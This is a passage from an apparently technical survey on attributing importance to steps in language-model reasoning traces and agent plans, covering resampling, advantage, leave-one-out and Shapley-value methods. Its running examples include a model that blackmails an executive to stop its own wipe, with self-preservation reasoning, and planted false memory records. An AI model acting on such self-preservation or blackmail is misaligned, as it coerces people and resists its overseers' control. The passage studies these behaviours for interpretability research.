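The same could happen with sentences in a trace. If a model writes about both survival and the urgency of stopping the wipe, removing one idea may change little while the other remains. So the low score for self-preservation is evidence only about removing that kind of sentence from traces that still contain everything else. *Model Incrimination* uses the reasoning text mainly as a source of hypotheses about motives, then tests them by changing the environment. It also tried to show that a model did *not* believe it was going against the user's wishes, but confounds limited confidence in that conclusion.

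### When absence is only a symptom

The formula for counterfactual++ importance compares traces in which an idea never returns with traces that contain it, but the two groups may differ in other ways. The idea might be absent because the model took a different approach, and that approach, rather than the idea's absence, might change the outcome.

A made-up case shows how large the error could be. Suppose that after the cut, half of the rollouts take a confrontational course and half a cooperative one. The confrontational rollouts end in blackmail 80% of the time and mention survival 90% of the time. For the cooperative rollouts, those rates are 10% and 20%. If mentioning survival has no effect, the true rate of blackmail is 45% with or without the sentence. But if the experimenter discards every rollout that mentions survival, eight out of nine of those left are cooperative, and their overall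 rate of blackmail is only 18%, which gives the sentence a score of about 0.17 even though it has no effect.

The repeated intervention avoids much of this problem because it cuts a rollout at the point where the idea returns and lets the model continue from there, rather than discarding the rollout. In the made-up case, a confrontational rollout that mentions survival loses that sentence but remains confrontational. Half the final traces are therefore still confrontational, and the rate of blackmail stays at 45%, which gives the correct score of zero.

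The difference can be stated exactly. Let $p(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ be the probability that the model writes sentence $t_j$ after the text $t_{<j}$. Discarding every rollout that contains the idea amounts to drawing each sentence with a probability proportional to

$$p(t_j \mid t_{<j})\;\mathbf{1}[t_j \not\approx S_i]\;h(t_{\le j}),$$

where the middle factor is 1 if the sentence differs from $S_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $h$ is the probability that the idea stays away from then on. The factor $h$ causes the bias, because it favors sentences that lead the model to where the idea is unlikely to come up. Cutting at each return and resampling removes $h$ and keeps the other two factors.

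This holds exactly only if the loop always cuts at the *first* return of the idea and continues until the idea no longer returns. The published pseudocode cuts at the closest match instead. If the model restates the idea loosely in sentence 20 and almost word for word in sentence 35, the loop cuts at sentence 35 and leaves sentence 20 in place. The loop also stops after a maximum number of rounds. If the experimenter then drops the traces that still contain the idea, the selection problem returns for the most persistent ideas.

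Repeated intervention can't separate ideas that the model puts in the same sentence. If it writes "I must survive, so I will threaten Kyle", replacing the sentence removes both the motive and the plan. Repeated intervention can also produce a trace that the model would almost never write on its own, even though the model wrote each sentence in it. If a model leaves out an idea only one time in ten at each of three points, only one trace in a thousand would lack it at all three without intervention. The outcome of such a trace may be unusual for reasons that have little to do with the missing idea.

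These problems affect the high scores for plans more than the low score for self-preservation. Selecting traces by what they lack will usually make an idea look more important than it is. It could produce a score near zero for an idea that matters only by canceling a real effect almost exactly. Some plan sentences also describe the outcome, such as the paper's example of a plan to email Johnson and threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe. If nothing like this appears in the trace, the model could blackmail him only by sending a threat it had never mentioned in its reasoning. A high score for such a sentence mostly reflects that models that blackmail someone usually write down the plan first. The high scores for leverage identification are more informative, because a model can notice the affair without deciding to use it.

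Ordinary resampling is less prone to this problem because it sets no condition on what comes later. Macar and colleagues give an example from a separate résumé-screening experiment. When a trace included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision.

### Sentences from the model and sentences from elsewhere

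An experimenter can also add an idea to a trace instead of removing it. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that express doubt, raise an ethical concern or suggest another approach. They picked on-policy sentences from the model's own resampled continuations. They wrote off-policy sentences by hand, or took them from another model or from the same model in a different context. They then examined the text within 128 characters of each insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued unaffected after 11.4% of the on-policy sentences and about 25% to 28% of each off-policy type. In their slides, Macar and colleagues suggest that the model treats off-policy text as irrelevant or as something it didn't write, and then ignores or overrides it, so they prefer on-policy text. Mathematics problems did not show the same pattern. There, the model continued unaffected after 32.3% of the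 on-policy sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones, although the average effect was still slightly larger for on-policy text.

Later work supports part of this explanation. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted reasoning that argued against a model's usual preference, such as for blockbuster games over indie games. Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its own preference in 48.6% of cases, often without identifying the inserted text as foreign when asked. Across models, how well a model recognized inserted text had almost no correlation with how often it resisted that text (0.08). Mismatched style mainly affected recognition, while mismatched preference mainly affected resistance. So a model may override an inserted sentence because the content conflicts with its preferences, even if it doesn't recognize the sentence as inserted. But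 models don't always disregard inserted text. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into traces and found that words from the inserted text reappeared more often when the model went on to a wrong answer than when it bypassed the error. An off-policy sentence that changes the outcome is therefore good evidence that its content can matter.

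## Should importance be a distance between outcomes or a gain towards one?

Resampling importance and its stricter variants are all KL divergences, so they measure how far a step moved the outcome distribution but not which outcomes became more likely. In September 2026, Du and colleagues proposed defining a step's importance as its advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning. A step's advantage is how much it raises or lowers the probability of one chosen outcome.

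### Value, Q-value and advantage

Each finished trace gets a reward $r$ of 1 if it has the chosen outcome and 0 if it doesn't. The value of a prefix $s$ is the expected reward when the model continues from there. The Q-value of a step $a$ is the expected reward when the model continues from the prefix with that step added. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid s],\qquad Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a],\qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

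In the earlier worked example, the plan raises the share of correct rollouts from 45% to 90%. The prefix has a value of 0.45, and the plan has a Q-value of 0.90 and an advantage of +0.45. If the model writes something else, only 15% of rollouts succeed, so the alternative has an advantage of −0.30. The model writes the plan 40% of the time and the alternative 60% of the time, so the weighted average of the two advantages is 0.4 × 0.45 − 0.6 × 0.30 = 0. This average is always zero because the value of a prefix is the weighted average of the Q-values of the steps that could follow it. Advantage therefore compares a step with what the model typically writes at that point.

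A Q-value alone would be a poor measure of importance. If the model follows its plan with "OK, let me do that", this filler sentence also has a Q-value of 0.90 but an advantage of zero. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning in general, interprets the advantage of an action as its causal effect on the expected reward, whereas a Q-value also includes rewards that the action did not cause.

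The Q-value of a step is the value of the prefix that ends with that step, so the advantages along a trace add up to the value at the end minus the value at the start. If the model would reach a given answer 95% of the time from the prompt alone, the advantages in a trace that ends in that answer add up to only 0.05. Single steps can still have large advantages, but only if losses at other steps cancel most of the gains.

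### The correct answer or the model's own answer

Du and colleagues use two versions of the reward. Correctness-based advantage rewards the correct answer, while self-advantage rewards whatever answer the original trace gave. The two are the same for a trace that reaches the correct answer, but they can differ a great deal for one that doesn't.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, but the trace ends in 18. Before one of its steps, 40% of rollouts give 12, 50% give 15 and 10% give 18. After it, 40% give 12, 10% give 15 and 50% give 18. The step has a correctness-based advantage of zero and a self-advantage of +0.40. It is therefore worth examining to find out why the model answered 18, but not to make the model more accurate.

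The choice of reward greatly affected how many steps counted as consequential. Du and colleagues call a step consequential if its advantage is above 0.1 in either direction with at least 95% probability. Across their traces, they found 7,563 consequential steps when they scored the model's own answer and 3,600 when they scored the correct one.

### The case for each measure

In the example with three answers, the step's resampling importance is about 0.64, all of it from probability moving between two wrong answers. Du and colleagues object that shifts among irrelevant answers can inflate the KL divergence in this way, and that it has no sign. *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) defines a critical step as one that shifts the answer distribution substantially toward the correct answer, but measures this shift with the KL divergence, which by itself would score an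 equally large shift toward a wrong answer just as highly.

Advantage is also easier to interpret. An advantage of 0.10 always means a rise of ten percentage points. With two possible answers, a rise from 45% to 55% gives a KL divergence of 0.02, but a rise from 89% to 99% gives 0.17, more than eight times as much.

The KL divergence is useful because it doesn't require choosing an outcome in advance. Suppose that in the blackmail scenario, a sentence leads the model to plead for its survival instead of accepting the shutdown. The sentence's advantage toward blackmail would be zero, so an investigator who scored only that outcome would miss it. Whether a shift is irrelevant depends on the question, and the right question may not be clear early in an investigation.

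The two measures are mathematically related. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, a step with resampling importance $D$ satisfies

$$|A|\le\sqrt{D/2}$$

for every outcome one could choose. If $D$ is below 0.02, no answer gained or lost more than ten percentage points. The converse doesn't hold, since a large $D$ is compatible with zero advantage toward any particular answer. An investigator can therefore use the KL divergence to rule steps out and advantage to interpret the rest. Both come from the same rollouts, so there is little reason to report only one. The inequality applies to the true distributions, and estimates from a limited number of rollouts can violate it.

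Advantage has no filter for replacements that repeat the original step, so in this respect it resembles resampling importance rather than counterfactual importance. Du and colleagues prove what a filter would do. If the model writes the step with probability $p$, its gain over all the *other* steps the model might have written is

$$A_{\text{other}}(s,a)=\frac{A(s,a)}{1-p}.$$

For the plan in the earlier example, this gives 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75, which is the difference between 90% and 15%. Du and colleagues call this the leave-one-out advantage, although the model rewrites all the later steps instead of keeping them. They didn't measure it, because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same. Filtered scores also become unreliable for very predictable steps. If the model writes a step 98% of the time, dividing by 0.02 turns an error of 0.01 in the advantage into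 an error of 0.5.

### Steps the model would supply anyway

Neither advantage nor resampling importance credits a step that the answer logically requires but that the model would write anyway. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a Boolean expression, a formula built from "true" and "false". A strong enough model reaches the correct answer from every point in its trace. A step that evaluates one part of the expression is logically necessary, and a substantially different step might have led to a wrong answer. But the step's advantage is zero, because the model's chance of success is the same before and after it. The outcome distribution doesn't change either, so the KL divergence is also zero.

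Du and colleagues reply that the step should score zero because an observer can predict the model's answer no better with it than without it, even if the solution is impossible without that step. They see advantage as a tool for problems at the limit of a model's abilities, where some runs succeed and others fail.

How convincing this is depends on what the score is for. Suppose the model works out the subexpression correctly 98% of the time, and every alternative ends in a wrong answer. The step's advantage is only 0.02, but its gain over the alternatives is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1, the largest possible. A low score for a predictable step like this one is right for explaining why some runs succeed and others fail, but it would mislead someone who wants to know whether the model could do without the step.

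The same thing happens when a model almost always fails. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) collected 334 difficult mathematics problems with no correct answer in 128 attempts. A small Qwen3 model compared its failed traces with reference solutions, found the first mistake in each and wrote a corrected step. Rollouts from just before the mistake succeeded 0.0726% of the time and those from just after it 0.0713%, so the average advantage of the mistakes was practically zero. With the corrected step in place, the success rate was 1.56%, about 22 times as high. The mistakes mattered in the sense that correcting them helped, but resampling could not show this because the model would hardly ever have written the correction by itself.

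### Consequential steps in Qwen3's mathematics

Du and colleagues measured self-advantage in traces from three small models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They took 30 problems from each of six sets, ranging from school word problems (GSM8K) to a hard American math competition (AIME). Each model attempted every problem ten times with its thinking mode off, which gives relatively short traces. The smallest model also attempted three of the sets with thinking mode on. Du and colleagues then ran 50 rollouts from every step.

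Consequential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the smallest model's steps with thinking mode off and about 0.5% with it on. Their effects were usually large, with a median change of about 31 percentage points. The two similar self-checking sentences from the geometry problem come from this data. The first had a self-advantage of zero, and the second, 85 steps later, had one of +0.42. The statistical method counts a change only if it belongs to a single step, so a conclusion that builds up gradually over ten steps may add nothing to the count.

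The leading types of step depended on whether the answer was right:

| Thinking mode | Traces with a correct answer | Traces with an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Expressing doubt or backtracking; self-checking | Stating the final answer |
| On | Computation; expressing doubt or backtracking | Stating the final answer, though several other types also mattered |

The result for incorrect answers suggests that the models often produced a wrong answer at the end instead of working toward it. With thinking mode off, they also reached wrong answers more often through a sudden jump than through a gradual climb. With it on, gradual climbs were more common than jumps (59% against 24%).

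Expressions of doubt score highly here, as they did for Bogdan and colleagues, but planning doesn't lead in any of the four groups. This doesn't refute the earlier finding, because the studies measured importance differently. Bogdan and colleagues averaged a score that excludes near-copies, which favors predictable plans, while Du and colleagues counted the share of steps above a threshold and excluded nothing. Du and colleagues also split the mathematics traces at blank lines, so one step could contain both a plan and the calculation that carries it out. Whether planning steps matter most therefore depends partly on the definition of importance and on where steps begin and end.

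Du and colleagues also tracked how the chance of a correct answer changed over each trace. In 24% of the smallest model's traces, rollouts from every step were more likely than not to be correct. Thinking mode raised this share to 61%. They conclude that thinking improves performance mainly because the model has effectively solved more of the problems before the response begins.

This conclusion goes further than the data. The value of an early prefix comes from complete rollouts, which include all the reasoning that follows. A model that reliably works out the answer over the next 200 steps will have a high value at the first step, even if it could not yet guess the answer. The result shows that thinking made success more predictable from the start, but not that the later reasoning was unnecessary. Forcing the model to answer at the first step would help show whether it already had the answer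 or still needed to work it out.

### When the prompt suggests an answer

Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning is honest by putting a hint in the prompt. If the model follows the hint without mentioning it, they conclude that the reasoning left out an influence on the answer. Du and colleagues used a similar setup to test whether any step of the reasoning still affected the answer once the prompt included a hint.

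The experiment used 100 stories from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each case, the community had strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong. The smallest Qwen3 model, with thinking mode on, judged each story twice, once with and once without a sentence in the prompt saying that an expert thought the author was *not* in the wrong. The model sided with the author in 37 cases without this cue and in 95 with it.

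Without the cue, 58% of the responses had at least one consequential step. With the cue, only 15% did, although the responses were nearly as long (about 16 steps on average, compared with 19). The drop also appeared in the 37 cases where the model had sided with the author even without the cue, so it was not limited to cases where the cue changed the verdict. In the five cases where the model resisted the cue, the two sets of responses had similar numbers of consequential steps, but five cases are too few to support a conclusion.

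Much of the drop follows from how advantage is calculated. Once the cue makes one verdict almost certain, the advantages in a trace that ends in that verdict must sum to nearly zero, so a large advantage at any step is unlikely. Like the threat in the blackmail scenario, the cue is also in the prompt of every rollout, so a sentence that repeats the expert's opinion can have no measurable effect even if that opinion decided the verdict. The test shows that the model's reasoning rarely changed which verdict it was likely to reach, but not whether the model needed to write some reasoning to reach it.

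### Step scores as training labels

Researchers estimated the success rate after each step to train models before others used such estimates to explain behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a whole trace based on its final answer, so it encourages useless steps in a successful trace and discourages good steps in a failed one. Working out which steps deserve the reward is called credit assignment.

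*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method of this kind, used to label about 440,000 solutions to mathematics problems without human annotators. For each step of a solution, a separate model, LLemma-7B, wrote eight completions. The "soft" label is the share of completions that reach the correct answer. The "hard" label is 1 if at least one completion reaches it and 0 otherwise. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a process reward model, which scores individual steps, on the hard labels and used it to train other models. The accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K rose from 77.9% to 84.1%, compared with 81.8% when the rewards depended only on final answers.

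Du and colleagues describe the Math-Shepherd label as mathematically equivalent to advantage, but its formula doesn't subtract the success rate before the step, so the soft label estimates a Q-value. The hard label is cruder because it records only whether any completion is correct. If a step cuts the chance of success from 90% to 30%, at least one of eight completions will still be correct about 94% of the time, and the step will then get the same label as a harmless one.

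*Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal et al., 2024) argues that rewards for steps should be advantages, meaning the change each step makes to the chance of success. In its example, a search can keep only some of its partial solutions. One step lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points from a promising position, and another raises it by 20 points from a poor one. Ranking by Q-value, the chance of success after the step, keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one.

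Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later applied the same idea to agents that write software. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to fix bugs in real programs. In each run, their method picks up to four decisions where the model was uncertain, favoring edits and commands over passive reading. For each decision, it restores the files to their earlier state, has the model take a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The original action's score is the result of the original run minus the result of the single alternative run. Since a run either passes the tests or fails them, the score can only be −1, 0 or 1.

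Li and colleagues compared this with ordinary training for the same length of time on the same hardware. Their model fixed 41.7% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test set, and the model with ordinary training fixed 36.7%. The gain depends on restoring the files with little compute. In a smaller experiment, it disappeared when restoring and replaying took four times as much compute.

### Why a noisy label can still be useful

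A single alternative run gives very little information about a single decision. Suppose the original action leads to success 55% of the time and the alternative 45% of the time, so the true difference is +0.10. Comparing one run of each gives the right sign about 30% of the time, the wrong sign about 20% of the time, and a tie about 50% of the time. Such a score can't explain why a particular run succeeded. But training combines the effects of tens of thousands of scores, and if similar decisions recur across tasks, the errors tend to cancel while the small true difference accumulates.

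Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, measured the problem in agents that answer questions with a search tool. Scores based on independently sampled alternative runs had the wrong sign 21.7% of the time. Even so, a method that uses such scores, Counterfactual Rollout Replay, raised the average accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model to 40.3%, compared with 38.1% for ordinary training with somewhat more computation. They then had the alternative run reuse the original run's random draws for everything after the changed decision, so the two runs differed less by luck. This lowered the share of wrong signs to 6.9% and raised accuracy to 42.7%. Their method requires tools that always return the same result for the same query.

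Training and explanation also call for different ways of allocating rollouts. With four alternative runs for each original run, Li and colleagues got better training results by testing four decisions once each (36.2% of bugs fixed) than by testing one decision four times (35.0%). They trained only one model for each setting, so the difference may be due to chance. To explain a particular decision, an experimenter would instead use most of the runs on that decision. Li and colleagues caution that their checks on which decisions the method picks don't prove that any one step caused the outcome.

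Labels that are poor for locating mistakes can still help choose good answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared process reward models trained on labels from rollouts, from a language model acting as judge, and from people. The model trained on rollout labels was the worst at finding errors in solutions, despite having the most data, and the model trained on human labels was the best, with the least data. But the model trained on rollout labels was better than the one trained on human labels at picking the best of eight answers.

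Rollout labels measure whether a model can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) finds that labels are overestimated when a model can reflect on its work, presumably because it can notice a mistake and repair it. This is noise for someone who wants to mark errors, but if the goal is to measure how much the mistake affected the outcome, a score near zero is correct because the model recovered.

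The choice of model for the rollouts also matters. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most of the noise in rollout labels to the limitations of the model that completes the solutions. Setlur and colleagues still recommend a different model from the one in training, because on average a model's own advantages lead to the same update as rewards for final answers, although they may make training less noisy. A very strong model is no better, because it succeeds from almost any step and so gives nearly every step a score of zero, as in the Boolean example. The most useful model succeeds after some steps and fails after others, and it can be weaker than the model in training. But its scores measure how each step changes its own chances of success, so explaining why a model acted as it did requires rollouts from that same model.

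## What if steps matter only in combination?

Resampling importance and advantage both score one step at a time, which can go wrong when a step's effect depends on other steps. For example, two steps may do the same job, so the plan needs only one of them, or a step may be useless without another.

The leave-one-out score shows the problem most clearly. Let $N$ be the set of all steps in a plan, and let $v(S)$ be the success rate when the plan contains only the steps in $S$. The leave-one-out score of step $i$ is the drop in the success rate when an experimenter removes that step and keeps all the others:

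$$\text{LOO}(i)=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\}).$$

### When either step is enough

Suppose an agent's first version of a program always contains a bug. Step A of its plan is to run the tests, and step B is to compare the output with a sample file. Either check reveals the bug, and the agent then fixes it.

| Steps in the plan | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 1 |
| A and B | 1 |

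Without step A, the agent still succeeds because of step B, so A scores zero. B scores zero for the same reason. Someone who trusted these scores might delete both steps, and the agent would then always fail.

Resampling a trace has the same weakness. If the model replaces the first check with something else but makes the second check later, the outcome stays the same. The repeated removal that Macar and colleagues use would not help here, because the second check may not resemble the first.

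In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how badly leave-one-out does in this situation. They studied memory records, which are notes from past conversations that an agent retrieves before answering a question. In 285 cases, they planted two false records that each spoiled the answer. In one case, two notes put a trip to Italy in January 2023 instead of December. Either note alone cut the success rate from 100% to 50%, and so did both together. Across all the cases, leave-one-out found only 12.3% of the planted records, while a method based on the Shapley value (explained below) found 83.2%. They built these cases to be redundant, so these results don't measure how often real plans or traces contain redundant steps.

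### When both steps are needed

Suppose the agent gets the password to an archive in step A and learns which file to fetch from the archive in step B. The agent needs both to succeed.

| Steps in the plan | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 0 |
| B only | 0 |
| A and B | 1 |

Suppose a plan always succeeds when two steps are both present and always fails when either is missing. Removing either step lowers the success rate from 1 to 0, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1. The scores add up to 2, although the two steps together raise the success rate by only 1. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses this case to prove that leave-one-out scores need not add up to the joint effect.

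One possible improvement is to remove steps in pairs as well as one at a time. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this on reasoning traces in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their basic method deletes one unit of text at a time and recomputes the probability of the original later text, without generating new text. Deleting random pairs as well improved their results only slightly.

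This is weak evidence that combinations are unimportant. Wei and colleagues fit a linear model to the deletions, in which the effect of removing two units is always the sum of their separate effects, so the model cannot represent either table. They also test only as many pairs as there are units. A text with 41 units has 820 pairs, so 41 random pairs cover 5% of them and will probably miss a particular redundant pair.

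### Sharing the credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a plan, it starts with no steps and adds them one at a time in a random order. A step's Shapley value is the average change in the success rate when that step joins, over all possible orders. For a plan with $n$ steps, it is

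$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the steps in $S$ have joined before step $i$.

Two steps can be added in only two orders, and each step comes first in one of them. If either step is enough, the first one added raises the success rate from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. If both steps are needed, the first adds nothing and the second raises the rate from 0 to 1. In each case, a step adds 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, ½. The two values add up to 1, the joint effect.

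*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four properties, and only the Shapley value has all four. The values add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the difference between the full plan and no plan. A step that never changes the success rate gets zero. Two steps with the same effect in every combination get equal values. If the outcome is a weighted sum of two other outcomes, each step's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those two.

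But the Shapley value is the same for two opposite situations. In the first table, removing one step does no harm as long as the other stays, while in the second, removing either one ruins the plan. The score in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* has a similar limitation. It averages the size of a step's effect with the earlier steps intact and the size with them altered, which would also come to about ½ in both situations.

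The leave-one-out scores do distinguish the two tables, so it makes sense to report them alongside the Shapley values. Another option is to measure the interaction between two steps directly:

$$v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})+v(\varnothing).$$

This is −1 when either step alone is enough and +1 when both are needed. Yang and colleagues average the same quantity over random sets of other records to find pairs that duplicate or depend on each other.

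### Estimating Shapley values from random orders

An exact Shapley value requires the success rate of every subset of the steps. A plan with $n$ steps has $2^n$ subsets, which is 1,024 for ten steps and about a million for twenty. A trace of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, has about $2\times10^{43}$ subsets. Each subset needs its own batch of rollouts.

Experimenters therefore shuffle the steps repeatedly. After each shuffle, they add the steps one by one and record how much each one changes the success rate. The shuffle only determines which steps are present, and those steps can still appear in their original order in the text. One shuffle of a 20-step plan requires measuring 21 success rates, so 100 shuffles require 2,100 instead of a million.

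The average over shuffles is correct in expectation but can be imprecise. Yang and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, even in the worst case, about 1,200 shuffles are enough to estimate the values of ten steps to within 0.1 with 95% probability. They used only 16 in their experiments. In the Italy trip example, the two false notes were paraphrases of each other, but their estimated values were −0.09 and −0.22.

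The experimenter also has to decide whether to reuse earlier results. A subset's success rate serves as the "after" for one step and the "before" for the next. If the experimenter runs new rollouts each time, the two estimates will differ by chance, and Naudot and colleagues show that the values may then not add up to the joint effect. Storing the first estimate makes the values add up and saves rollouts, so an exact sum may only mean that the program stored its results. Shah avoids storing estimates across shuffles because reusing one noisy number makes the values look more certain than they are.

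In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of evaluations by sampling a limited number of subsets of each size. With up to $m$ samples per size, their method needs at most $2mn^2$ evaluations for $n$ steps, compared with $2^{n+1}$ for the exact calculation. For $m=10$, the reduction is tiny with ten steps (2,000 against 2,048) but large with twenty (8,000 against about two million). They applied the method to mathematical expressions in worked examples in the prompt, and left the surrounding words in place. They assume that these expressions rarely duplicate each other. That may hold for short worked examples, but is doubtful for long reasoning traces, where models often repeat and check their results.

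Naudot and colleagues propose a shortcut that computes Shapley values within a small window of neighboring steps and always keeps the steps outside it. With a window of three, a 20-step plan needs 144 evaluations. However, if two redundant steps are more than two places apart, each is always present when the other is tested, so both score zero again.

### Finding the decisive step in an agent's run

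Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (June 2026) is an open-source program for finding which step made an agent's run fail. It can test single steps and estimate Shapley values. The single-step test resamples one step of the failed run and compares the share of bad outcomes in the rollouts with the original outcome.

Shah's support agent looks up an order, decides to issue a refund and calls the refund tool. Suppose it decides to issue a refund only 30% of the time. If it redoes the decision, the rate of bad outcomes falls from 100% in the failed run to 30%. If it redoes the lookup, the rate also falls to 30%, even if the lookup doesn't influence the decision, because the agent then redoes the decision too. Mahale's irrelevant coin toss appeared to have an effect for the same reason.

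Shah solves this by picking the *latest* step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Shah calls this step the point of commitment, since it is the last point where a new choice could still have saved the run. In the example, redoing the refund call changes nothing, so the point of commitment is the decision.

The rule can give a different answer when the experimenter runs more rollouts. Suppose the agent ends by writing a confirmation, and in 5% of cases it cancels the refund while doing so. With 20 rollouts, this effect will usually be indistinguishable from zero and the rule will pick the decision, but with 1,000 the rule will almost certainly pick the confirmation. Requiring a minimum effect size, as Du and colleagues do for consequential steps, would prevent this.

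A more basic limitation is that the rule selects one step even if two are responsible. Shah tested the program on a synthetic model, a small random process with a known answer, in which a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. The joint effect of the two steps is 0.91. This corresponds to each step going wrong 30% of the time when the program redraws it, since both then go wrong in 9% of new runs, compared with 100% in the failed run.

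The single-step test assigns too much credit in this case. Redoing the first step also redraws the second, so the failure rate drops to 9%, an effect of 0.91. Redoing the second step while keeping the wrong first step lowers the rate to 30%, an effect of 0.70. The two effects add up to 1.61, and the rule picks only the second step although the failure required both steps.

To estimate the Shapley value, the program keeps some steps as they were in the failed run and resamples the others. Keeping either wrong step raises the failure rate from 9% to 30%, and keeping both raises it to 100%. Each wrong step therefore adds 0.21 to the failure rate if it is the first one kept and 0.70 if it is the second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.455. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third one. The estimates summed to 0.909, close to the true total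 of 0.91.

Shah validated both methods only on synthetic cases, which shows that the program calculates what it should, but not that it can find the decisive step in a real agent's run. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) replayed 172 decisions from 43 runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores by typing commands. It compared each original action with four alternatives, using 16 rollouts per action, and only 3 of the 172 effects had an interval that excluded zero. Zhang's comparison differs from Shah's, but with so few clear effects, a rule that depends on such intervals would often have no step to pick.

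Sharing out responsibility also matters less to someone who only wants to repair a failed run. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model suggest three corrections for a step and count the step as responsible if at least one turns failure into success. If a failure requires two mistakes, correcting either one is enough, so it is useful to flag both. They report repairing 42.7% of 1,299 failed runs, but on three of their four benchmarks the program predicted the result of a correction instead of rerunning the rest of the task.

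### Subsets of a reasoning trace

Computing the Shapley value requires the outcome for arbitrary subsets of steps. For a reasoning trace, many of these subsets are texts that the model would never write. In the trace about the number 66666, one subset contains the conclusion that the number has 19 bits but none of the calculation behind it. The model might copy the answer, which would give the conclusion credit that belongs to the missing calculation. Or it might disregard the conclusion because nothing supports it.

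Leo Gao encountered this problem in an early application of Shapley values to reasoning traces, *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (2023). Gao changed one number in GPT-4's solutions to school mathematics problems and let the model continue. Of the solutions that had been correct, 68% still reached the correct answer. One possible reason was that the model drew on several earlier numbers at once. If it takes the most common of three values, changing one has little effect, but the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit.

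Gao estimated the values by replacing numbers with underscores. In one example, the credit was spread more widely in more capable models. The spread was equivalent to an even split among about two earlier numbers for text-davinci-001 and about three for GPT-4. Gao warned that text with these underscores is unlike what the model normally handles, so its behavior may not be representative.

A reader of the post objected that Shapley calculations add steps in any order, whereas the order of text matters. This is partly easy to address, because the sentences can keep their places in the text whatever order the experimenter adds them in. It is harder to deal with the fact that later sentences depend on earlier ones. Frye and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for other kinds of data. For example, ordinary Shapley calculations on census records can combine "never married" with "husband", and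 a model's prediction for such a person means little.

One remedy they discuss is to fill in the missing parts with values that fit the parts that remain. For a trace, this would mean sampling a missing sentence that fits the text both before and after it. A language model writes from left to right, so it cannot do this directly. Shah's program resamples a missing step from the text before it and may then insert a later step from the original run, so an agent that has just refused a refund could still issue one.

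Frye and colleagues propose averaging only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If every sentence in a trace can depend on all the earlier ones, the only such order is the one in which the model wrote them. Every subset is then a prefix that the model can continue from normally, and a step's value equals its advantage.

Advantage can therefore be seen as a Shapley value restricted to one order. The scores still add up to the joint effect, but equally important steps no longer get equal credit. If either of two steps is enough, the first scores 1 and the second 0; if both are needed, the scores are reversed. In Shah's synthetic case, the two steps would get 0.21 and 0.70. Frye and colleagues consider unequal credit an advantage when one factor determines another, because the credit can then go to the original cause. But when either step is enough, the scores don't show that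 the later one would have worked without the earlier one.

Arbitrary subsets are less of a problem for plans that an agent is given. A list of instructions without the third and fifth is still a plan someone might write, and a short list has few enough subsets to test many of them. *SkillShapley* (2026) treats each instruction in an agent's skill file as a player and keeps the instructions in each subset in their original order.

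## How are the steps of a plan given to an agent measured?

An agent that receives a plan in its prompt can see the whole plan throughout the run, so a later step can change its earlier actions. For example, the agent might start by looking for the test files because the fourth step tells it to run them. Experimenters therefore can't measure a step's effect by comparing rollouts from just before and just after it, as they do with a reasoning trace. Instead, they keep the task fixed, change the plan and compare complete runs.

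Deleting a step works better in a plan given to an agent than in a trace, where later sentences still contain what the deleted one led to. The agent redoes the whole task without the deleted instruction, so none of that instruction's results remain. The leave-one-out score then measures the instruction's total effect, given the other instructions. But this is the effect of telling the agent to do something, which can differ from the effect of doing it. If an agent always runs the tests, told or not, the instruction to run them scores zero even though the tests may be essential.

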